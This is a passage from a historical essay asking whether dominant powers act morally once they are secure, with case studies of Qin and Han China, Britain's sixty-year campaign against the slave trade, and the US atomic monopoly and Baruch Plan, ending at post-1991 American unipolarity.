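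Qin after 221 BC was in the opposite position, with no serious rival and a huge demand for labour. If a ruler's need for people were enough to protect them, Qin's subjects should have had some leverage, and a few did. In 212 BC the emperor moved 30,000 households to a new town beside his tomb and 50,000 to Yunyang, at the start of a new road to the northern frontier. He freed them from taxes and labour service for ten years, but convicts got nothing comparable. The emperor needed his subjects as much as any Warring States king had, but they no longer had another kingdom to go to. If that explains the difference, Hui's argument depends at least as much on the chance to leave as on the ruler's need, and people under any government that ruled everywhere would lack the same protection, however much it relied on them.

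Fear of revolt can restrain rulers in some of the ways a foreign rival does. The founders of the Han, who remembered that a revolt had brought them to power, cut the land tax to a fifteenth of the harvest. Their successors cut it to a thirtieth, although the Xiongnu had by then become a formidable power and the court could have used the money. Similarly, Polybius thought the Roman Senate respected the people's wishes partly out of fear. Around AD 30 a Han emperor abolished universal military service and came to rely on professional soldiers, convicts and allied nomads. The historian Mark Edward Lewis links this partly to the danger that peasants with military training would rebel. Over the next two centuries many farmers became dependants of great landowners. Hui's argument would lead us to expect this, but landowners had been buying up farms for generations before universal service ended,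 so its abolition cannot be the whole cause.

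## Britain's campaign against the slave trade, 1807–1867

Rome and Qin treated many people worse once they had beaten their rivals. Britain is the best-documented case of a dominant state that used its position to do something better. Parliament banned British subjects from the Atlantic slave trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years British governments bribed, pressed and sometimes attacked other countries to make them end it too. The Royal Navy had no equal in those years. It had broken French and Spanish sea power at Trafalgar in 1805, and Blackburn points out in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that this victory removed the threat of invasion.

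Britain also had the most to lose from ending the slave trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. In 1805 British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, a crop that depended on slave labour. Both shares were rising.

### What Britain gave up

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape asked when a state will pay heavily for a moral end. They began with the most expensive example they could find in modern history. Such a case is useful for forming a theory but is a poor test of it, and they acknowledge that other cases are needed to show how far their conclusions apply.

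They call a policy costly moral action if a government justifies it on moral grounds and if, on balance, it harms the material interests of the state's own citizens, whether in money, lives or national security. Most citizens should also know that it costs something, and its strongest supporters must pay part of the cost. A small group that made everyone else pay would only have hijacked the state. The American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War does not meet this standard, because the United States was also fighting for its own security. British anti-slavery does. Kaufmann and Pape estimated its average cost in each year from 1808 to 1867:

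| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Loss of the slave trade and of sales to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

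Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, but these rows add up to 1.95. They do not explain the difference of 0.17. They may have left out reduced exports to West Africa, which are exactly 0.17, because that row overlaps with supplies to slave traders. This is a guess, since compensation and lost customs revenue also add up to 0.17. On either total, Britain gave up nearly 2 percent of its income every year for sixty years, while the untied aid of rich countries averaged 0.23 percent between 1975 and 1996.

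The warships, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 percent. Lost trade makes up about three quarters of the whole, and its figures are much less certain because they depend on what British merchants would have earned had they kept trading in slaves. Shipowners who left the slave trade presumably found other cargoes. If the rows count lost sales rather than lost profits, they overstate the country's loss, perhaps greatly. The historian David Eltis calculated that Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in slave-trade profits during the forty-seven years before 1807. History Reclaimed's *Britain, Slavery and Anti-Slavery* (2021), an advocacy paper that defends Britain's record, cites this comparison as proof of generosity. The comparison also suggests that the profits were modest, whereas Kaufmann and Pape's figure for the lost slave trade is eleven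 times their figure for suppression. The trade might well have grown after 1807, which would narrow the gap, but 1.8 percent is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

The damage to the sugar colonies is easier to measure. In the thirty-five years after 1807, production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850.

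Kaufmann and Pape also count about 5,000 British deaths, most of them from disease. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts the navy's losses at more than 1,500. Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers in the West African garrisons, officials, and men on expeditions inland, which may explain much of the difference.

### The search for a selfish motive

French and American observers suspected, with some grounds, that Britain wanted to stop and search foreign ships to control the seas. Hurst Publishers' *Remembering Abolition* recounts how the lawyer James Stephen persuaded William Pitt, the prime minister, that abolition could be used against France, since it would let Britain claim a right to search ships on the Atlantic. Blackburn adds that by 1807 British politicians knew the United States was likely to end slave imports the following year, and did not want the Americans to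 get the moral credit.

These motives help explain the vote of 1807, but not why Britain kept up the campaign for sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape looked for material gains from the later campaign and found hardly any. British trade with Africa in other goods did not grow as some abolitionists had promised. The naval stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes. By the late 1830s the main remaining importers of slaves were Cuba and Brazil, and cutting off their supply would raise the price of sugar in British shops. It would have helped the West Indian planters, but they no longer had any political influence.

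Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian and later his country's first prime minister, argued instead in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that West Indian slavery was already in decline and that abolishing it served British capitalism. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, says that a general consensus has formed around the economic explanation in this century. Kaufmann and Pape say that specialists have discredited the idea of a decline, and the record sugar production of 1805 supports them. Howard Temperley, in a 2006 essay quoted by Victorian Web, pointed out that dominating the trade and outproducing Cuba and Brazil would have served Britain's interests best. But MPs did discuss money in 1807, and Santin (2014) concluded from their debates that both the economic benefit of leaving the trade and the abolitionists' rhetoric mattered.

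Economic explanations work better for 1833, when Parliament voted to free the slaves in the colonies. Sugar prices had fallen by then, and many planters were in trouble. Leon-Ablan (2024) found that MPs were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. Revolts destroyed property and made slaves a worse investment, so owners had more reason to accept compensation. Leon-Ablan estimates that slave revolts in the Caribbean changed the votes of 37 to 43 MPs in this way.

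Kaufmann and Pape argue that the case contradicts realism. A realist state should not offend a military power whose help it might need one day, or let its relative wealth decline. Britain did both. Its patrols contributed to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and to a bitter quarrel with France. Kaufmann and Pape also link that quarrel to the Crimean War. Britain, estranged from France, turned to Russia in 1845, and their understanding encouraged the tsar to take risks against the Ottoman Empire that he might otherwise have avoided. Each step is plausible, but there are too many of them to put much weight on the conclusion.

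The campaign refutes the claim that great powers never make sacrifices for moral ends, but it is consistent with some versions of realism. Waltz allowed that safe states could pursue other goals. The countries that gained most at Britain's expense were Cuba, a Spanish colony, and Brazil, and neither could threaten it. Britain was also a rich island with the strongest navy in the world, and could afford to lose a share of the sugar market.

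### Why the abolitionists were willing to pay

Kaufmann and Pape think cosmopolitanism, the belief that all people have equal worth and that our duties to them do not stop at a border, explains less of Britain's campaign than it seems to. Many theorists of moral action in world politics would expect Britons to have acted because they came to care about Africans as fellow human beings. But by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long regarded slavery as immoral, and in 1772 a court ruling ended the power of masters over slaves who reached British soil. Yet there was no significant movement to stop the trade until the 1780s.

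The change, in their account, was the growth of the Protestant Dissenters, the Quakers, Baptists, Methodists and others who worshipped outside the Church of England. The law kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices and made them pay tithes to the Church of England. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed their missionaries, and the colonial clergy condoned it. The Church itself owned two slave plantations on Barbados. Dissenters came to see the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as a single corrupt group, and attacking slavery was one way to attack all three. Their plans for the freed slaves showed little respect for African cultures, since they wanted to turn them into pious Christians and docile workers.

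The abolitionists were also afraid. Many believed that God punishes nations, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment. In 1807 Stephen told his countrymen to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". To a believer, giving up 2 percent of the nation's income was a cheap way to avoid destruction. This complicates the idea that security frees a state to act morally. Britain's admirals may have thought the country was safe, but the people who pushed hardest for abolition thought it was in mortal danger.

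Kaufmann and Pape argue more generally that people who think their society is just will want to save its strength, because worse states may attack it and because it could do more good later. Some British conservatives who thought slavery immoral opposed abolition for this reason. In Kaufmann and Pape's view, only people who think their society is corrupt will put its reform ahead of its wealth. They conclude that a state is likely to make large sacrifices for foreigners only as part of a programme of reform at home. They warn that a single powerful state may pursue such a programme without waiting for others to agree, and that the rest of the world may not welcome it.

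*The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) supports part of Kaufmann and Pape's argument. Individual Britons signed petitions or stopped buying slave-grown produce because they thought their own nation was complicit, and the responsibility they felt had geographical limits. But Kaufmann and Pape may distinguish too sharply between religious and humanitarian motives. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the trade, citing its inhumanity, even though they expected to lose sales in Africa.

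### How a minority won in Parliament

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, could count on about thirty committed members, known as the Saints. Kaufmann and Pape call the way they won a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups swap votes, each supporting what the other wants most. The Saints had nothing to swap, because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed with one another about almost everything else. A larger party had to decide that the popularity alone made helping them worthwhile.

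Abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with some 390,000 signatures in 1791 and 1792, when nearly one adult man in five signed. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the trade gradually. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) describes two irreconcilable schools of thought among historians about the role of Dundas, the minister behind that compromise. The House of Lords shelved the matter, and then war with revolutionary France made any reform look like a first step toward revolution. French republicans' support for abolition also hurt Wilberforce's cause.

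By 1806 opposing slavery had come to look patriotic, because Napoleon had brought it back to the French colonies. Trafalgar had also made the empire safer. After Pitt died, a coalition determined to pass abolition took office. Conservatives who had spent a decade suppressing reform societies needed to show that they listened to the public. Abolition was an easier concession than votes for the middle class because its effects would fall overseas. Parliament banned the slave trade to captured French colonies in 1806 and the whole trade early in 1807.

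The timing roughly fits the hopeful prediction, since abolition stalled when danger appeared and passed when it faded. But the danger of revolution at home blocked abolition at least as much as the danger of invasion did. And when abolition passed in 1807, Britain was still at war with Napoleon, who had beaten the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz.

By 1833 the abolitionists had more power. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men, and Dissenters now made up about 21 percent of the electorate. Abolitionists asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation and published the names of those who did. At least 140 pledged candidates won seats. In May 1833 abolitionists delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in the country. That August Parliament passed the government's emancipation bill.

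The bill paid slave owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had owned. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5 percent of a year's national output. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person, but a Parliament full of landed gentlemen was unwilling to take property without paying for it. Former slaves also had to keep working for their old masters as so-called apprentices until another wave of petitions ended the system in 1838.

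The abolitionists' worst defeat was over sugar duties. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which protected the colonies' freed workers from competition with slaves. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to equalise the duties, but it fell after thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it on the issue. The protection cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, though, and in 1846 the supporters of free trade won. Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar and bought more slaves to grow it, so British consumers were helping to pay for the slave trade while the navy was trying to stop it. By the late 1840s traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa.

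In 1850 William Hutt, an MP who thought the patrols were futile, moved to withdraw the squadron from West Africa. The Commons voted him down. Kaufmann and Pape give several reasons. The Foreign Office had had a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and officials had grown used to the policy. Some leaders felt that national prestige depended on it. Above all, the Dissenters' share of the vote was larger than the gap between the two main parties at elections, and no government wanted to risk alienating them.

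*The long campaign*, by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, studies the votes on ending the patrols and finds that MPs' support for the patrols was explained mainly by ideology, as Marginal Revolution reports. This does not fit easily with the view that politicians were afraid of losing Dissenters' votes, and it suggests that many MPs had come to believe in the cause by the middle of the century. Both explanations could hold if Dissenters tended to elect such men. Either way, a Parliament that cared a great deal about public spending was willing to spend money on principle. The patrols also continued through the Crimean War, though Russia was far from threatening Britain itself.

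### What naval supremacy made possible

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that domestic politics mattered most and that international constraints affected British behaviour only at the margins. But they studied sixty years in which Britain ruled the sea, so their evidence cannot show what the Dissenters would have achieved in a weaker country. A state could give up its own slave trade without naval supremacy, as Denmark had already done with its much smaller trade from 1803. Britain needed supremacy to force other states to give up theirs, and it owed that supremacy to men who did not necessarily share the Saints' aims. Petley (2015) recounts in *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition of the Slave Trade* that Horatio Nelson, who commanded at Trafalgar, was privately hostile to Wilberforce.

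The West Africa Squadron began patrolling the coast in 1819 with a few ships. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty. Over the century the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. But between 1811 and 1850 traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade, so the navy freed fewer than one for every ten who made the crossing.

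Law was one reason the navy did no better. While Britain was at war, it could stop and search enemy ships. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in the case of *Le Louis*, a French slave ship, that Britain had no such right in peacetime. He said no government could free Africa "by trampling on the independence of other states in Europe". Britain then had to negotiate a separate search treaty with each country, and slavers switched to the flag of whichever country had not signed, often the United States (MacMillan 2012, *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*).

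Britain treated strong and weak countries differently. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but French public anger at British seizures forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. In 1841 Britain tried to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, but backed down when the United States objected. It backed down again in Cuban waters after 1858 because it feared that the Americans might seize the island. Portugal could not retaliate in these ways. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, although the Duke of Wellington cited Scott's ruling against the bill and the Lords at first rejected it. Three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain.

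Britain put the most pressure on Brazil. It had recognised Brazil's independence in the 1820s on condition that Brazil outlaw the slave trade. Brazil did so in 1831, but the law had no effect and imports soon boomed. When Brazil moved to end its slave-trade treaty with Britain in 1845, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships and depots on shore. That September Brazil passed another law against the trade and enforced it. Nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages had been sailing under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag, so Brazil's enforcement did far more to suppress the trade than the patrols off Africa had.

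Kaufmann and Pape count Brazil among the successes of British coercion. MacMillan calls the claim that force ended the trade there a half-myth. Naval force had failed for decades, he argues, and it succeeded in 1850 partly because the Brazilian state had become strong enough to enforce a ban and its ruling elite had reason to want one. British pressure and Brazil's capacity had both increased since 1831, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But MacMillan's account makes it hard to believe that naval force could have ended the trade in a country whose government was unable or unwilling to help.

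The campaign also drew Britain further into Africa. In 1851 it intervened in Lagos, a slaving port in what is now Nigeria, to install a more cooperative ruler. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed Lagos in 1861. MacMillan attributes the annexation to the failure of the earlier interventions and to pressure from the Church Missionary Society. This fits the pattern Gilpin describes, in which a stronger state finds more and more places it has to control, though Britain's stated reason was a good one.

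Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for most of the 1830s and later twice prime minister, called the suppression of the slave trade the proudest achievement of his life. McGregor, in a thesis on Palmerston's motives, found that a sense of moral duty and sincere humanitarian impulses were mixed with a desire to advance British interests. In 1839, the year of the Portuguese bill, the Chinese government confiscated and destroyed a huge stock of opium that British merchants were smuggling into the country. Palmerston sent the navy, and China had to pay for the opium, open more ports to British trade and cede Hong Kong.

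Britain's first war with China also met moral objections in Parliament. William Gladstone, then a young Conservative, told the Commons in 1840 that he knew of no war more unjust in its origin, and the government survived the vote by nine. In 1857 the Commons voted by a majority of sixteen to condemn Palmerston's conduct at the start of a second war with China, but he called an election over it and won.

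## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a weapon that no other country had. This lead was more dramatic than Britain's command of the sea when it turned against the slave trade. Nobody could say when Britain's lead would end, but American scientists had already warned that other countries would soon catch up. Some American officials wanted to put the bomb under an international authority. Others wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, or attack it, before it could build a bomb. The United States offered international control on terms that the Soviet government refused, and never issued an ultimatum.

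### How strong the monopoly was

For most of the period the United States had very few bombs. The table below gives the official figures from a U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet (1993). Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the figures that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the same years.

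| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers readers to the 1993 release for the years before 1962, which is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. The thirteen bombs of 1947 had a combined explosive force equal to 260,000 tons of TNT, about 20,000 tons each.

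Hardly anyone in Washington knew how few atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the real number at about seven at the end of that year. None of the air bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed for loading atomic bombs. President Harry Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him the size of the stockpile. That year's war plan, Broiler, still targeted 24 Soviet cities, according to the newsletter article *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*.

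The Soviet Union had the advantage on land. It had cut its army from 500 divisions to 175 after the war, but the Western powers had only about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in western continental Europe. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that the number of divisions exaggerates Soviet strength, because many were well below full size. Even so, American planners assumed that in a general war the Red Army would overrun the continent and hold it for at least a year. American territory was extremely safe because the Soviet Union could not bomb it, but America's allies were exposed, and American bombs could not have saved them quickly.

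Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years and one month after the first American test. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, usually said it would take twenty years. He believed that the United States and its allies could buy nearly all the world's good uranium ore, and he thought Soviet industry was too primitive for the work. He kept the ore purchases secret, so outsiders could not check his reasoning, and he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. Truman believed him. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

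### An offer to give up the bomb

International control meant putting atomic energy under a body with authority over all governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how this might be done. He did so partly to keep the subject inside his own department. Acheson and Lilienthal turned to a group of consultants, who produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, did most of the drafting.

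The consultants thought inspection would not be enough, because a country with its own uranium plants could always divert some of the material. They therefore proposed that no country have such plants. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous activity. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed no government would be far ahead of the others. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists almost immediately, and correctly, doubted that it would be.

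The report gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not say whether the existing ones would be destroyed or passed to the United Nations. It also deliberately left out how to punish a country that cheated, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Its drafters counted on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article.

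Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made three changes to it. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. Countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. He also changed the order of events, so that a survey of every country's uranium and other atomic resources would come first and the United States would give up its bombs last, once the new authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

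Baruch and the American press cared most about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the survey and kept both the information and its bombs.

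Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946 with a plan that reversed Baruch's order of inspection before disarmament. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up the only bombs in the world before anybody had inspected a Soviet factory. In December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

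Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and bombers could have used that information. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, so the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in reality. Stalin also did not want foreigners travelling around his country, and in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

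The newest evidence is a set of cables from Stalin's personal papers, which the historian David Holloway discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* in 2020. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position looked weak because the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. The cables show that Stalin took the negotiations seriously as politics, but Holloway does not think they show that he wanted an agreement. He quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up the American ones.

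American support was also thin. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but Baruch would accept only a deal that required no real concession, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Baruch's proposal hardly counts as costly moral action by Kaufmann and Pape's standard, because the United States gave up nothing by offering it and would have made most of its sacrifices at the end, after everyone else had submitted to control.

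Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about governing later technologies such as AI. They were struck that so radical a proposal became official policy, which they attribute to the shock of the bomb and the recent war. They also found that hard-headed officials were important supporters but quickly changed sides, and that men about to leave office, such as the war secretary Henry Stimson, were readier than others to back an idealistic plan. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a mortal danger. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal forces on both sides or Stalin's early death. They caution that this is one case. They also relied mostly on American sources, although the cables that Holloway discusses are consistent with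 their view of Stalin.

### The case for an ultimatum

If the Soviet government would not accept international control of atomic energy, the United States could try to force it to. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay of the air force, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The political scientist James Burnham recommended subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed. The defense secretary, James Forrestal, did not go that far, but in 1947 he described the time before any rival could attack with atomic weapons as "our years of opportunity".

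The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but by the late 1940s he wanted a world government with a monopoly of serious weapons, because he thought states with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that the Western countries should form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and go to war if it refused. He was inclined to think the Soviet Union would give way.

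Historians have argued for decades about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguished three positions:

1. The West should attack.
2. The West should threaten to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts control, and the Soviet Union will probably accept.
3. The West should make the same threat, although the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

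Perkins argues that Russell never held the first position. In a September 1945 letter, Russell wrote that an American war for world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. He held the second position in public from 1945 to 1947. He became more pessimistic after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and in a private letter that May he endorsed the third position and said he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In November he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet policy did not change, the alternatives were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He said the choice between the first two was clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, which he denied.

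Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks "preventive war" is the wrong term even for the conditional versions of Russell's proposal, because Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. Perkins replied that he did not mind what people called it. Douglas Lackey objected that an ultimatum demanding a country's sovereignty is barely conditional. Perkins answered that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep its socialism.

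The moral difference between Perkins's second and third positions depends entirely on a guess about Stalin. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so anyone who made the threat would have had to accept the war. He expected that war to be short, but the official stockpile was thirteen bombs when he spoke to the Royal Empire Society. He knew no more about its size than the American planners had, and his policy might have produced the long war in Europe that he most feared. NZPA's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, a news agency report of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam that October, records his prediction that if war came after the Soviet Union had built up a store of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy the continent while America bombed it.

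### Why Washington held back

Military weakness is the simplest explanation for American restraint, and a convincing one for the first three years. The air force did not have enough bombs and did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. A limited strike would probably have started a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe give a crude estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for restraint in 1950. The United States then had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had only just begun to build its own, though Western armies were still far smaller than the Soviet one.

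Ordinary Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. In early 1946, soldiers overseas demonstrated against delays in sending them back. This made it hard for any president to start another war. But war-weariness was not an objection in principle, since a 1947 poll found a majority willing for their country to use atomic weapons first. Public support for preventive war grew in 1950, after the Soviet test.

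Hope of agreement can explain only a short period. Truman may have put off hard choices while the United Nations was negotiating, but by early 1947 the Baruch Plan had no real chance of adoption, according to the OSTI history of the bomb project, and by the middle of that year even Oppenheimer wanted to withdraw from the talks. Officials were instead confident that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union, and most of the military establishment believed that Stalin wanted to avoid a war. Officials also expected the monopoly to last, so they saw no need to hurry. Some were so sure it would last that they opposed spending money on equipment to detect a Soviet test.

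There is also some direct evidence of moral inhibition. In July 1948 Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman had said the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

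The fullest official rejection of a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union is in NSC-68, a strategy paper written in the spring of 1950 by a small State and Defense Department group under Paul Nitze. Drew, in *NSC-68*, places it among the founding documents of containment. The group gave military reasons first, estimating that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet government to surrender and that Soviet armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It then argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It also expected many people, especially in Western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a decent order afterwards. The moral argument was therefore partly about consequences for American power.

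This evidence shows that senior officials had moral objections to starting a war and thought the public shared them. It does not show that these objections prevented an attack, because for most of these years an attack would have been unwise as well as wrong. A better test would have required a United States that could attack without losing Europe, which it never could while it alone had the bomb. The evidence also supports a moral inhibition only against starting a war. Truman had approved the bombing of two Japanese cities, and his planners intended to bomb Soviet cities if war came. In 1949, admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for an atomic blitz was immoral while asking for money to launch atomic strikes from aircraft carriers.

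### A lead with an end date

An expiring lead can make its holder more afraid even if the rival does nothing new. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war today would kill 10 million people and a war after the rival has its own bombs would kill 100 million. A government that only wanted to minimise expected deaths would choose war today if it thought the chance of a later war was higher than 10 percent. The deadlier the later war would be, the smaller the chance needed to justify fighting now. A government with a permanent lead could wait for evidence that the rival was dangerous, but one whose lead is about to end accepts the risk of the deadlier war by waiting.

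In his argument at Westminster School, Russell assumed that without world government a later war was nearly certain, so any less destructive war seemed worth fighting. But nobody in 1948 had evidence to put a number on that chance, and the Soviet Union and the United States have not fought a nuclear war since. That does not prove the risk was below 10 percent, because a country can take a large risk and survive. But a government that started a war then would certainly have caused deaths, whereas the deaths in a later war were a forecast.

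Fear also depends on when the holder expects the lead to end. Russell thought the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, so in 1947 he wanted the West to confront it within a year or two. Groves thought it would take twenty years, and most officials who accepted something like his estimate saw no need to choose between giving up the bomb and going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about the Soviet programme could have made preventive war a real possibility. If so, the secrecy and bad forecasts that spoiled so much American planning may also have helped keep the peace.

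The American lead also frightened the Soviet Union. The destruction of Hiroshima made Stalin speed up his own programme, so the monopoly helped to bring about its own end. In the game in the first section, if holding back while the other side armed would be a disaster, a government needs to be almost certain of the other's restraint before it holds back itself. Stalin had no such certainty about a country that had just used the bomb twice, and the calls in American newspapers for a preventive strike can't have reassured him.

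The Soviet test of August 1949 came far sooner than Washington had expected, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Truman did not attack, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. By then its stockpile had reached 841 weapons. Russell gave up the idea of an ultimatum, though for some years he still thought war preferable to Soviet rule over the world. After Stalin's death in 1953 he became a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons and argued for peaceful coexistence, which had not been among his three alternatives in 1948.

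## The United States after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States lost its only military equal. Its lead now extended beyond a single weapon, as in the years of its atomic monopoly, to nearly every kind of power, and had no obvious end date. According to *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009), in 2006 the United States produced more than a quarter of the world's output at market prices and accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending. Its own military spending took about 4 percent of national income, down from nearly 10 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. No other state or combination of states could send a large force outside its own region without American help.

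After the Soviet collapse, the United States became what political scientists call a unipole, the only great power in a system where no other state or likely coalition can match it. Other governments remain independent and can refuse to do what a unipole wants, so it is not an empire. The United States is the best modern test of whether safety frees a state to act morally, because its leaders often talked about human rights and democracy and much is known about how they made their decisions.

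### What theorists expected

In 2000 Waltz wrote that the absence of serious threats gave the United States "wide latitude in making foreign policy choices". He quoted Colin Powell, the country's senior general, who said in 1991 that he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". Waltz did not expect the United States to use this latitude well. He argued that the Soviet threat had kept American policy constant and that without it policy would become capricious, because a dominant power acts abroad only when it feels inclined to.

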